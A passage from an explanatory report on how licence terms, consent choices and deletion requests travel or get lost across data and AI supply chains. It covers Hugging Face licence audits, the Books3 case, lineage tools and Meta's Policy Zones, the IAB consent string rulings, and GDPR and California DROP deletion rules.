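Big publishers did no better. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, seven had both. The design of the two sites is probably part of the reason. On GitHub, the licence is by custom a separate file that is copied with the code, whereas publishers on Hugging Face choose a licence for the model card, the page that describes the model, and rarely add the file. Model cards also tend to shrink when one model is derived from another. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the parent's card is on average about twice as long as the derived model's.

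The researchers mostly searched for files with names such as LICENSE or README, so they could have missed licence texts stored elsewhere. They checked this by scanning 1,089 repositories in full, and found that the filename search had caught at least some of the licences in 93.6% of them. The error is too small to explain the missing texts.

They also checked whether copyright notices reach the next handoff, starting only from datasets and models with complete paperwork. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 links, or 28%. This sample is very small, and the links come from at most 23 datasets. Even if the links were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%. Applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 links, or about 6%, which is a firmer figure. The researchers looked for the same wording, so a paraphrased notice would count as lost.

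The group warns that someone who reuses a work without meeting the conditions may fall outside the licence and have no permission. The risk is much greater when the person who chose the label did not own the work. If the owner published a model as MIT but forgot to add the licence text, a user can find the standard wording elsewhere, though perhaps not the right name for the copyright notice. An owner who chose the label would also have an awkward case against someone who relied on it.

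### Labels that were wrong from the start

The Data Provenance Initiative, a project by legal and machine learning researchers, audited 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It compared the licence labels on three websites with the licences the datasets' creators had given, and found many faulty labels.

On Hugging Face, 69% of the datasets had no specified licence, and the figures were similar for GitHub and for Papers with Code, a site that links research papers to their code and data. The researchers read the papers and repositories by hand and cut the unspecified share to about 30%. Many creators had therefore set terms that did not appear on the website where developers look for them.

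*A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024) found that licence labels were more permissive than the creator's licence in 27% of cases on Hugging Face, 29% on GitHub and 16% on Papers with Code. It also found that contributors often mistook a repository's code licence for a licence to the data.

The Queen's University studies start from the dataset's licence label. If that label is more permissive than the creator's terms, a chain can preserve it and still violate those terms. The studies don't count these cases in the losses they report.

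Books3, a dataset of about 197,000 books in plain text, carried a false licence label. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_books3* gives the licence as MIT, but it also states that the dataset contains "all of bibliotik", a pirate library. The authors and publishers had not given the library any right to license their books. TensorFlow's *the_pile_books3* lists the same data with "No known license", so developers could find different licence information depending on which page they read.

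The research group EleutherAI included Books3 in the Pile, a much larger collection of training text. A 2023 investigation, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that Bloomberg confirmed using Books3 to train BloombergGPT, and that EleutherAI's director did not dispute its use in the group's GPT-J. Gizmodo reports that The Eye, the site that hosted the files, removed them after a takedown request from the Danish group Rights Alliance, whose members had published around 150 of the books. Hugging Face now marks Books3 as defunct. Removing the files did not change models that developers had already trained on them. Anthropic, which had also used Books3, later settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

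### What a lost label proves

All of the group's chains depend on developers disclosing their training data, but only 136,890 of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 (7.1%) had such disclosures in a form that software can read. Licence terms could survive better or worse in the other 93%. A developer who discloses sources may also be careful about licences, but a company that buys all its data under contract may publish nothing despite having little to hide. Formats for AI bills of materials could record the links between datasets, models and applications, but no tool fills them in automatically. The studies also exclude private pipelines, so they offer no direct evidence on what happens to terms between, say, an enrichment vendor and a credit-scoring firm.

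The counts also depend on which rules the researchers apply. In the 2025 study, the group found a conflict in 35.5% of links between a model and an application. The rate was 3.2% under the compatibility rules in the European Union's Licensing Assistant and 1.1% under the rules from an earlier academic study, mainly because those older rules were written for ordinary software and barely cover AI licences. Of the conflicts the group found, 84.9% involved a model with an AI licence in an application with a permissive one. Without those, about 5% of links conflict. The 35.5% figure therefore depends largely on the group's view that AI licences require an application to include the model's terms even if its own code has a different licence.

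That reading seems right for many AI licences, but an application can sometimes drop a label without breaking any terms. The researchers find applications by looking for code that loads a model by name. Such code often downloads the model from Hugging Face when the program runs, so the application's files may not contain a copy of it. A duty to keep a notice with every copy would then not apply to the application. An MIT label on the application covers its own code and doesn't change the licence on the model, though a developer could easily miss the difference.

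A developer may not need a licence to train a model on a dataset, and a licence can only set conditions on acts that need permission. Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* states that copyright law often permits AI training, and that the conditions in CC licences therefore have limited application. In the EU, an exception allows text and data mining of works to which the developer has lawful access, subject to certain conditions. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether training is fair use.

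Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) notes that the rules on training copies vary around the world, and American courts have also disagreed. In 2025 a federal judge accepted Meta's fair use defence in a case about books. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had built an AI search tool using material derived from headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross competed with Thomson Reuters, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) points out, and competition with the original work counts against fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026)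 argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

The ruling may matter more for datasets than for novels. Mahari and colleagues argued in 2023 that fair use is less likely to protect a developer who trains on a dataset built for training, because the developer uses it for the purpose its creator intended. On that argument, the researcher who labelled the shop names would have a better chance of enforcing the non-commercial condition than a novelist whose book was in Books3 would have of using copyright to stop training.

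If the licence does apply, its conditions can be easy to meet. Creative Commons suggests that a developer could satisfy an attribution condition with a link to the source of the training dataset. Share-alike is stricter, because a developer who publicly shares a model based on share-alike material would have to use the same licence. Nobody has settled whether a model is legally an adaptation of its training data, so nobody can tell how many of the 14,939 lost share-alike labels were breaches.

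The position is clearer when an application developer distributes a copy of someone else's software, because courts in the United States and France have enforced open-source conditions. But those cases concerned code that people wrote. Chae and colleagues point out that copyright requires a human author, so model weights may not qualify, and if they don't, there is little to enforce in a licence on them. A separate acceptable-use policy is also weak when the licence already grants broad rights without the policy's limits. Alibaba publishes such a policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache-2.0, which grants those broad rights, and the model cards don't mention the policy.

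Jewitt and colleagues recommend that rights holders who need compliance add a contract or make users accept terms before downloading the data. That would avoid the doubts about copyright, but a contract binds only the people who accept it. About 12% of the datasets in the Data Provenance Initiative's audit contained annotations made with OpenAI's models, whose terms prohibited using the output to develop competing models. A developer who downloads one of those datasets from Hugging Face may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

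## What can data lineage tools track?

Licence labels disappear partly because people have to copy them by hand from one project to the next. Software can do some of that work. Data lineage tools record where data came from, how a company transformed it and where it went, and policy tags can travel with the data and list its permitted uses. The largest working systems belong to single companies that control all their own software. The advertising industry has made the main attempt to build a system that works between companies, with mixed results.

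### How software captures lineage

Most companies transform tables with SQL, a language in which each query names the tables it reads and the table it writes. Suppose the credit-scoring firm runs a query that divides each customer's rent by their income and stores the result as a rent-share column in a features table. A parser can extract from the query's text that the features table depends on the payments and income tables, and that the rent-share column depends on the rent and income columns but not on the landlord's name. Thousands of these dependencies form a graph that links each column to the columns computed from it. An engineer who learns that the income figures were wrong can follow the links from that column to every score they affected.

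Ordinary programs move data too, and they are harder to follow. Meta (2025) illustrates its methods with the religion that people enter in Facebook Dating, which the company may not use to personalise its other products. One tool analyses program code without running it and maps the routes the data could take, including some through code that never runs. Meta therefore adds probes, which sample the data that enters and leaves a program during real requests and compare the two. If someone enters "Buddhist" and the word appears in a longer log entry, the probe records a flow with high confidence. If someone enters two religions and the program logs only the number two, nothing matches, and Meta keeps the pair as a low-confidence flow for people to review.

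For machine learning, Meta reads the configuration files of training jobs, which list the input datasets and features and the output model. Before any of this could start, the company had to list its tables, code and models, describe their structure and label their contents, which took several years and covered millions of items.

### One lineage event

Tools from different suppliers need a common format to exchange these records. OpenLineage, an open standard, has each job report its own progress. A job sends a START event when it begins and exactly one closing event, marked COMPLETE, ABORT or FAIL. Every event must state the time, the software that produced it and the version of the format. The scoring firm's query might end with an event like this:

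| Part of the event | Content |
|---|---|
| Type and time | COMPLETE, 2 April 2026, 02:14 |
| Run | A unique code for this run of the job |
| Job | compute_rent_share |
| Inputs | The payments table and the income table |
| Outputs | The features table |
| Facets (optional) | The columns in the features table, the columns each one came from, the text of the query, the owner of the table |

Facets are optional in OpenLineage, so two companies can both follow the standard while only one records columns. A tool that has only a job's inputs and outputs may link every input to every output. A job that reads three tables and writes two would then have six links, some of them probably false. OpenLineage has a newer facet in which a job can list its actual links, and its documentation says other tools should not infer additional ones.

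Commercial products also limit how much lineage they record. Google Cloud's *Integrate with OpenLineage* explains that its service skips column-level information if a message contains more than 1,500 column-level links. A feature table with 200 columns, each calculated from ten others, has 2,000 links, so the service would skip this information for a type of table common in machine learning.

Even a complete column graph cannot show which customers' payments went into a particular average. A database can keep that record row by row, but *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that storing it can make queries more than 10,000 times slower. The paper instead proposes rewriting each query to check the rules as it runs. In its example, an expense report may not treat a meal as more than 50% business use. This enforces the rule with little overhead, but the database stores no row-level record,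 so an auditor could not later look up which receipts contributed to a total.

### Sticky policies

Lineage events describe what a job did, and they do nothing to stop it. The idea of attaching the rules to the data itself goes back to Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner, who proposed "sticky policies" in 2002. People's privacy preferences would travel with their data, so that every recipient could follow them. According to Pearson and Casassa Mont (2011), in *Sticky Policies*, the proposal lacked a strong method of attaching the policy. The two researchers, who worked at HP Labs, used encryption. For the handoff from the budgeting app's operator to the enrichment vendor, their method would work as follows:

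1. The operator writes the policy, such as "budgeting and fraud checks only; delete after 1 March 2028", and encrypts the customer's record with a new key.
2. It locks that key, together with a digital fingerprint of the policy, so that only a trust authority can open it. The trust authority is an independent organisation that both companies accept. The operator signs the locked key and sends it to the vendor with the policy and the encrypted record.
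3. The vendor sends the policy and the locked key to the trust authority and asks for access.
4. The trust authority checks the vendor, for instance by requiring a signed promise to follow the policy, and logs the request.
5. If the vendor passes, the trust authority sends it the key. The vendor can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered the policy.

The vendor can't read the record until the trust authority has logged the vendor's promise, which gives an investigator more evidence than a tag in a spare column would. But Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledge that once the vendor has decrypted the record, the duties are no longer bound to the data and the vendor can do whatever it likes with it. Somebody must also run the trust authority, and every company in the pipeline has to install software that can handle the packages. The researchers built the core of the system in a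 British research project, EnCoRe, and planned to try it with a customer.

### The join rule

Information-flow control restricts where data can go after a program has gained access to it. The software copies a tag from each piece of data to everything calculated from it, and it blocks any attempt to write the result to a place with looser rules. The main difficulty is deciding which tag to give a result that has several sources.

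Suppose the app's payments table is usable for {budgeting, fraud checks} and the appended income table for {fraud checks, marketing}. The operator joins them, so that each row contains a customer's payments and income. Anyone who uses the joined table uses both sources, so a purpose is permitted only if both tags include it:

{budgeting, fraud checks} ∩ {fraud checks, marketing} = {fraud checks}

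The operator may no longer use the joined table for budgeting, even though the customer shared the payments for that purpose. Prohibitions, by contrast, accumulate, so a ban on resale in either table applies to the joined table. The earliest deadline also applies, so the operator must delete the joined row when the vendor's terms for the income expire, unless it removes the income column first.

Adding a third table, usable for {marketing, product research}, would leave no permitted purpose. Permitted purposes run out quickly as sources accumulate. Suppose a company recognises ten purposes and each table has a 70% chance of permitting any one of them. Combining five tables leaves an average of 1.7 purposes, and combining ten leaves none about three times in four. Tables within one company probably overlap more than that, because one privacy notice often covers many of them, but tables from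 many suppliers, combined into a training set, may not.

The rule is also stricter than European law, which lets a company weigh whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. A program that compares sets of names can't make that judgment. When it blocks a job that seems harmless, the engineers who need the result will look for a way to remove the tag. Removing it is sometimes justified. For example, the rule would give the average rent of 50,000 customers the same tag as a single payment, even though the average reveals almost nothing about any one customer.

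*Picachv* (2025), a research system for data analysis, builds the exceptions into the policy. Each table cell has a policy that lists the operations that may loosen its restrictions. When an analysis combines data from several sources, such as patient records from hospitals in California and Texas, the software combines their policies too. The app's operator could specify in advance that rents become usable for any purpose once a query has averaged them over at least 1,000 customers. Engineers would not have to ask for an exception each time, but somebody would have to anticipate every legitimate operation.

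### Meta's Privacy Aware Infrastructure

The largest documented system that works this way is Policy Zones, part of Meta's Privacy Aware Infrastructure. Meta (2024) explains that it previously relied on checks at individual points in its code and on lists of who could open each dataset. Those methods required constant audits and physically separate copies of data for different purposes, and they did not scale to requirements that spanned dozens of systems.

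With Policy Zones, an engineer attaches a label to a source, such as MESSAGING_DATA for information about when messages were delivered. Software checks each flow out of that source as it happens, and at first only logs violations. Engineers resolve each one by labelling the destination, cutting the flow or recording that the protected data does not reach the destination. They then turn on enforcement, which blocks new violations.

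Meta (2025) says the system controls access to millions of datasets in its data warehouse, analyses tens of millions of flows a day and checks user consent trillions of times an hour. Jha and Aydin (2026), two Meta employees, say in their conference talk *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* that the lineage graph behind it has billions of links. These figures show that automatic tagging is possible at a very large scale, but they all come from Meta, and none of them measures how many labels were right.

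The company is fairly open about the difficulties:

- Integration took years, and a single complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers.
- The early checks used too much computing power for Meta's busiest systems, until redesigns made them ten times more efficient.
- Code written in general-purpose languages can hide the link between what a job reads and what it writes. Where Meta can't track such code, it still keeps the data separate.
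- Policy Zones exists in two versions, one for jobs that process whole tables and one for programs such as web services. Meta needs a separate process to carry requirements from one to the other.

Meta also ran into shrinking permissions, which it calls label creep. If a job touches any restricted data, everything it produces inherits the restriction. Meta's remedy is reclassification, a controlled way to stop a label from spreading. Depending on the label, an engineer may need to get approval from a human reviewer, or show that another privacy system protects the data or that a mathematical technique has hidden the individuals in it.

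Meta's first policy language could express enough exceptions to make reclassification unnecessary, but engineers struggled to understand why the system had blocked them. The company switched to plain labels and handled the subtler cases through reclassification. The change made the system usable, but it also made some of the most difficult decisions depend on the quality of a review.

When a training job reads labelled data, the software also puts the label on the job and on the model it produces, so Meta's spam filter carries the label MESSAGING_DATA. Engineers can override the inferred label. The check covers the job as a whole, and Meta compares it to checking a query instead of every row the query reads.

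Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) extends the method to people's conversations with an AI assistant through the company's smart glasses. The lineage graph traces a conversation from the web server through the logs and the warehouse to a training job and its checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). It also records which checkpoint answered a request, along with the input and output. A job that uses the protected data can start only if the rules permit all its datasets to be used for that purpose.

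All of this depends on Meta being able to put the same software library into every system it runs. The operator of a budgeting app can't put a library into its enrichment vendor's systems, let alone those of the vendor's cloud provider.

### The advertising industry's consent string

Online advertising has used a shared tag to record consent choices since 2018. The tag is part of the Transparency and Consent Framework, which is run by the trade association IAB Europe and followed by most European consent banners. When someone makes a choice on a banner, the banner software encodes it in a short text called the TC string. The software stores the string in the person's browser and passes it to the companies involved, according to *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* (2024). On phones, the string is in local storage, where advertising companies can read and decode it, according to *The TCF doesn't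 really A(A)ID* (2026).

The string is a series of binary fields written as letters and numbers. It always begins with C, the code for version 2. The source code of one decoder, Docs.rs' *iab_gpp 0.1.2*, shows fields for the time of the choice, the banner software and its version, and the language. The string then has one binary digit for each purpose, and a 1 in the first position means the person agreed to let companies store information on the device. Other digits record which companies the person accepted.

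The digits can be interpreted only with the Global Vendor List, which IAB Europe updates every Thursday. Rijo (2026), in *Global Vendor List*, counts 953 companies and 11 purposes in October 2026. Each company has a permanent number and declares its purposes, its legal basis and how many days it keeps data. The string includes the version number of the list that the banner showed. If a company joined in version 180 and receives a string made under version 175, it knows that the person never saw its name. Before passing data to a partner, the company must also use that version of the list to check whether the partner has a legal basis. Flow-down clauses leave this check to lawyers.

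Until this year, a company on the right version of IAB Europe's vendor list could not be sure that the consent banner had displayed its name. ConsentBit's *IAB TCF v2.3* (2026) reports that consent strings created since 28 February 2026 are invalid unless they list the companies disclosed to the person. Verve, an advertising technology company, says in *IAB TCF 2.3* that it will anonymise personal identifiers before sharing them downstream if the string does not list the vendor concerned. The string still does not cover every company, and Google has specified a second one for advertising companies that are on its own list but not on IAB Europe's.

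A recipient can check that a consent string is well formed but not that it is true. The format has no digital signature, so a string that records a real click looks the same as one that a programmer pasted into a web page. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) found a script on n-tv.de, a German news site, that sent a fixed string to another company. On deadline.com, requests still carried the old consent after the visitor had withdrawn it. On time.com, the string in the network traffic granted more consents than the one the banner software reported.

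A string can also accurately record invalid consent. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) cites an estimate that reading the basic information about every company on a banner would take about 40 minutes per website. The paper concludes that real-time bidding rarely, if ever, obtains valid consent, because people can't understand what so many companies will do. In the Xandr decision, Datatilsynet likewise looked at what Grindr's users had been able to understand and refuse, which no string could have established.

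### What the courts decided about the string

In February 2022 Belgium's data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 over the framework and ordered it to submit a plan to comply with the GDPR. IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the string is personal data and whether an association that writes the rules, but never sees the data, can be a controller.

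The Court of Justice held in *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024) that the string is personal data when someone can, by reasonable means, link it to an identifier such as an IP address and so identify the person. It can be personal data for IAB Europe even though the association can't make the link without outside help. IAB Europe's *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) reports that the Court also found the association can be a joint controller for creating and using the strings, because it influences that processing for its own purposes and sets binding rules for it. Its responsibility does not automatically extend to what advertisers then do with people's data.

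On 14 May 2025, the Market Court annulled the Belgian Data Protection Authority's decision against IAB Europe on procedural grounds but confirmed the infringements and the fine, according to the authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). The court held that IAB Europe is a joint controller for people's recorded preferences, but not for processing that takes place entirely within OpenRTB, the protocol for the advertising auctions. Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025) adds that the court replaced the decision with its own and endorsed most of the authority's findings. IAB Europe (2025) welcomed the judgment as confirmation of its limited role.

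The case affects anyone who designs tags for other kinds of data. A tag on a customer's rent payment that records the customer's choices is probably personal data as well, so it needs its own legal basis and a place in the privacy notice. The organisation that writes the standard may become answerable for the tags, even though it never handles a payment. IAB Europe warned that defining controllers this broadly would discourage industry bodies from developing standards. The ruling on later processing limits that risk, but it leaves no central body answerable for companies that receive a tag and ignore it.

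### Formats for other kinds of data

Outside advertising, the formats exist but are much less connected. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) can express permissions, prohibitions and duties in machine-readable form. PROV, from the web standards body W3C, describes how one thing was derived from another. A bill of materials lists a product's components, which for a model can include its datasets. However, the licence studies found that no tool fills in the bill automatically.

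*On Durable Data Usage Policies across AI Model Supply Chain* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes joining these pieces. Data providers and users would each write policies, and software would compare them at every step and derive a new policy for each resulting dataset or model. The three-page position paper sets out requirements and points to earlier prototypes, so it is more a plan than evidence that companies will adopt such a system.

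A shared format also needs a shared vocabulary. If the app's operator tags payments for "fraud checks" and the scoring firm's software recognises only "security", the join rule gives an empty set. If somebody treats the two terms as equivalent, and "security" at that firm includes screening job applicants, the software would allow a use of the customer's payments that the operator never permitted. The advertising industry avoided this problem by setting 11 purposes for everyone, which is easier within one industry than across banking, medicine and AI training.

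### Where the trail breaks

The two companies on either side of a handoff often see quite different things:

| What happens to the customer's record | What the sender's lineage tool can record | What the next company receives |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled job exports a table as a text file | The job and the columns it exported | Rows without tags |
| An analyst pastes figures into a spreadsheet | Perhaps that the analyst opened the table | Figures with no stated origin |
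| A job computes a rent share | The two columns it came from | The number 0.33 |
| A model turns payment references into embeddings | The table and the model | Lists of numbers that nobody can read |
| A developer trains a model | The datasets and the checkpoint | Weights, perhaps with a model card |

Even inside the company, a lineage tool records only jobs that run in systems connected to it, so it misses manual copies, such as when an analyst photographs a screen or emails a spreadsheet. Encryption protects the data only until the analyst opens the file and can copy its contents.

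Methods that compare values cannot trace features or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) to their source. A rent share of 0.33 could belong to a customer who pays €1,200 out of €3,600 or €600 out of €1,800, and an embedding of "rent Anna and Tom, flat 4" contains none of those words. The sender can still connect them to their source through the record of the job, but that record stays in the sender's systems unless the sender chooses to share it. The sender may not want to, since a lineage event can include the text of its queries and the addresses of its databases. Even if the sender shares the record, the recipient would have to trust its contents, because proving what a job did requires signed evidence of the kind auditors are beginning to use.

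Training records have the same limits, plus another that arises because developers build on each other's models. A lineage tool can show that a dataset contained the customer's payments, that a training job used the dataset, and that a later job started from the resulting checkpoint. But if the credit-scoring firm downloads a finished model and trains it further, the firm's own lineage graph begins with the download. Any information the first developer had about the customer's payments would have to come from the model's documentation, which most models on Hugging Face do not provide in machine-readable form.

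## How does a deletion request reach every copy?

When the budgeting customer asks the app to delete everything, the app's operator can use its lineage records to find the customer's rows in its own systems. The enrichment vendor, the credit-scoring firm and anyone who bought from them hold other copies and will probably keep them until they hear about the request. Under European law, each company is supposed to pass the request on. California has built a central list of deletion requests that data brokers must check.

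### Telling the next company

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that erases data must tell each recipient, unless this proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But the article doesn't require recipients to erase the data, and whether they must depends on their own legal position.

The enrichment vendor is a processor, so it has to follow the operator's instruction to delete and pass that instruction on to the labelling firm. The scoring firm is a controller, so it checks whether one of the grounds for erasure applies to its own copy. It might answer that it still needs the payment history to assess credit risk, and the customer would then have to object under Article 21. If the app's sale of the data was incompatible with the budgeting purpose, as seems likely, the customer could also argue that the firm's copy was unlawful from the start.

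The duty to tell recipients applies only to a controller that erases the data. If the scoring firm lawfully refuses to erase it, the firm doesn't have to tell the lender about the request, so the lender may never learn of it.

The app's operator should rarely be able to rely on the exception for disproportionate effort, because it sold the data to a few firms it can email. An advertising exchange that sent the data to thousands of bidders has a stronger case for the exception, although it chose to share the data that way.

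Article 17(2) covers data that a controller has made public, where it may have no list of recipients. Suppose the operator published a file of coded transactions for a programming competition, and the salary dates and shops in it identify the customer. If the operator has to erase those transactions, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers processing them about the erasure request. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. The operator could email everyone who registered for the competition and post a notice on the download page, but it may never find the people who got the file from a friend. Taking a dataset down doesn't reach existing copies either. Developers had already trained on Books3 when The Eye removed it.

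### The directory entry that came back

A deletion can also fail because a company upstream sends the data again. For example, a subscriber asked Proximus, a Belgian telecommunications company, to leave his details out of its public telephone directories. According to Orrick's *EU Court of Justice says controllers of personal data must take reasonable* (2022), Proximus removed the entry, then put it back after receiving an update to his data.

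The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on the dispute in *Case C-129/21* (27 October 2022). Publishing the entry depended on the subscriber's consent, so his request to be removed could count as a request for erasure. Arthur Cox's *Withdrawal of consent* explains that the court then went further than Article 19, using the accountability duty in Articles 5(2) and 24 to require technical and organisational measures for telling other directory providers that the person has withdrawn consent.

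According to the CJEU's *The controller of personal data is required to take reasonable steps* (2022), the directory provider Proximus had to tell both the companies it had sent the data to and the company that had supplied it about the deletion request. The law firm Wiggin explains that the supplier must be told because the telephone operator automatically forwards its subscriber list to directory providers, so the next update will undo the deletion unless the operator corrects its list. Proximus also had to take reasonable steps to inform search engines. Where several controllers rely on the same consent, the person needs to contact only one of them.

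Suppose the budgeting app's customer agreed on one screen to share data with a scoring firm and a marketing firm, and both rely on that consent. If the customer withdraws consent at the marketing firm, that firm must tell the app's operator. The operator must then leave the customer out of its next monthly file and tell the scoring firm about the withdrawal.

The ruling helps less when each company relies on its own legitimate interest, as the scoring firm probably does. There is no shared consent to withdraw, and Article 19 requires a company to notify only those it sent the data to. The customer could persuade the scoring firm to delete its copy, and the operator could send a new one a month later. A regulator could extend the court's reasoning to this case, because the duties in Articles 5(2) and 24 don't depend on consent, but the judgment concerned consent.

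### California's single request

When California's governor signed the Delete Act in October 2023, residents could already ask a data broker to delete their information, but they had to ask each one separately. Kramer Levin's *California Passes the Delete Act* put the number of registered brokers at about 500. The act defines a broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship.

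Its central tool is the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to the public on 1 January 2026. Brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August. CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* sets out the procedure:

1. The customer proves that they live in California. A separate state service does the check, and DROP keeps only the result.
2. The customer enters identifiers, such as a name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number. They can add the advertising ID of a phone or the identification number of a car. DROP hashes each entry.
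3. Each registered broker downloads the hashed lists at least once every 45 days. It must take every list whose identifiers it needs to find the people in its records.
4. The broker puts its own records into a standard format, hashes them with the same algorithm and looks for identical strings.
5. When it finds a match, it deletes the person's information and directs its service providers and contractors to do the same.
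6. At its next session, it reports the result to DROP.

The standard format matters because changing one character changes the hash. Brokers must convert names to lower case and remove spaces, accents and punctuation, so that "Björn O'Connor-López" becomes "bjornoconnorlopez". They must reduce a phone number to its last ten digits. A broker may still miss a customer who gave DROP a new email address if it has only the old one. Brokers that sell enrichment often accept near matches when they look people up for a client, but comparing hashes finds only exact matches. The regulations partly close that gap by requiring any further standardisation that a broker knows will produce more matches.

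Under this timetable, if a broker downloads its lists on 1 September and the customer submits a request on 2 September, the broker need not see the request until 16 October. It may report the outcome as late as 30 November, 89 days after the request.

The California Legislature's *AB 883* (2026) has since shortened the cycle to 30 days, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) lists it among the bills the governor signed. The bill was not an urgency measure, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 883* (2026), so the change would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2027. The same wait would then be at most about 60 days.

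California's rules also cover data collected after a deletion request. A broker that finds no match must keep the deletion list and compare newly collected records with it before selling them. A broker that has deleted someone's information must repeat the deletion in every cycle and may not sell new information about that person. To do this, it has to keep a small record of that person, which it may not use for anything else.

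That safeguard puts some trust in the brokers. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) describes hashing as a way to make entries inaccessible to state employees and to reveal a person to a broker only if there is a match. But there are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and brokers have the algorithm. If the algorithm is fast, a broker could hash every number and learn which ones belong to people who requested deletion. The regulations forbid this use of the lists, but hashing alone doesn't prevent it.

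### What a broker may keep

The duty also covers inferences based even partly on information from third parties, so a broker that labels a Californian a "likely renter" from purchased records must delete the label as well as the records. This goes further than the FTC's order against General Motors, which did not cover the brokers' driving scores.

However, the broker does not have to delete information that the customer gave it directly or information covered by other laws, including credit reports. It may also keep data from public records. The budgeting app's operator has a direct relationship with its customers, so a customer who wants the app's own copy deleted must also ask the operator.

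The regulations also define "delete" broadly. A broker may de-identify the information or merge it into totals instead of erasing it, and may leave it in backups until the broker restores those backups or uses them commercially. A broker could therefore strip the identifiers from a customer's payment records and supply the records to a developer as training data, if the result met the legal standard for de-identified information.

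CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the easily misread statuses that people see after making a request.

| Status | What the broker has reported | What it may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Record deleted | It found a match and deleted what the law required | Exempt information, and the record that keeps the deletion in force |
| Record exempted | It found a match, but the law lets it keep everything | All of it |
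| Record opted out of sale | Several people matched the identifier | All of it, but it may not sell or share it |
| Record not found | Nothing matched | Perhaps a record under another email address or phone number |
| Pending | Nothing yet | All of it |

If two flatmates once gave the same phone number, a data broker can't tell which of them made a deletion request, so it stops selling both people's information but deletes neither record.

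DROP's main gap for machine learning is that it doesn't reach companies that buy data without reselling it. A broker must direct its own service providers and contractors to delete, but the section of the Delete Act that creates this duty doesn't require it to tell the companies that bought the data. A buyer that is itself a broker will find the customer on its own list, but a lender or model developer that doesn't resell the data is not a broker and has no list to check. The CCPA has a rule similar to Article 19, but it applies to requests that people send to a business directly.

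Brokers must disclose some of these sales. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) explains that brokers must declare each year whether they shared data with developers of generative AI. A customer can learn that a broker did so, but the broker doesn't have to name the developer. The agency also reports that some brokers have filed incorrect registrations, which carry a fine of $200 a day.

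Another law signed this year, SB 923, helps customers who write to a company themselves. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, it extends the CCPA's right to delete, which covered information collected from a person, to include information collected about them. A Californian should then be able to have the app's operator delete the income figure that the enrichment vendor supplied, which was unclear under the older wording.

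### Early evidence of compliance

Californians have taken up DROP quickly. CalPrivacy counted about 325,000 sign-ups by 10 July 2026 and more than 550,000 by the beginning of October. The agency reports in White's *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that 30% of registered brokers began processing requests in the first week of August. The other 70% may still have been on time, since they had 45 days to download their first list.

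According to CalPrivacy's FAQ, by October 99% of the people who signed up had had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. The agency describes these as results for the first three months, but it published them on 6 October, little more than two months after processing began.

The figures show that at least 100 brokers took part and that many of them hold data on the same people. They give little information about the rest of the roughly 650 registered brokers, because the agency did not publish the share that had completed a cycle. The brokers also report their own results, so if one gives the status "record not found", neither the customer nor the agency can tell from that whether it had no record or searched badly. Independent audits could test this, but they don't begin until 2028.

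Journalists at CalMatters and The Markup are attempting an outside test of deletion. In The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (30 June 2026), they asked residents to request their data from some of the largest brokers before the August deadline and again afterwards. Comparing the two answers would show whether a broker's file had shrunk, grown or disappeared. No results had appeared by early December 2026. This method is better than counting statuses, but it depends on brokers answering access requests honestly, and a broker that can't match a person for deletion may also fail to match them for access.

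CalPrivacy's published fines under the Delete Act have so far concerned registration. In August 2026, the agency fined the advertising company Cybba $52,400 for missing the 2025 registration deadline, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. In September, it announced a similar action against SalesIntel Research, which sells a product that identifies website visitors. Both companies must now process requests through DROP, as CalPrivacy (2026) reports in SalesIntel's case. By early December, no fine for ignoring a DROP request had become public.

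Starting with registration makes sense because an unregistered broker never downloads the list and customers have no reason to suspect it exists. Enrichment vendors are among the companies at risk. The law firm Willkie (2025) reports that the agency fined Accurate Append, a data-appending company, for registering late. Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* advises businesses that sell enrichment or appended data to check whether they count as brokers.

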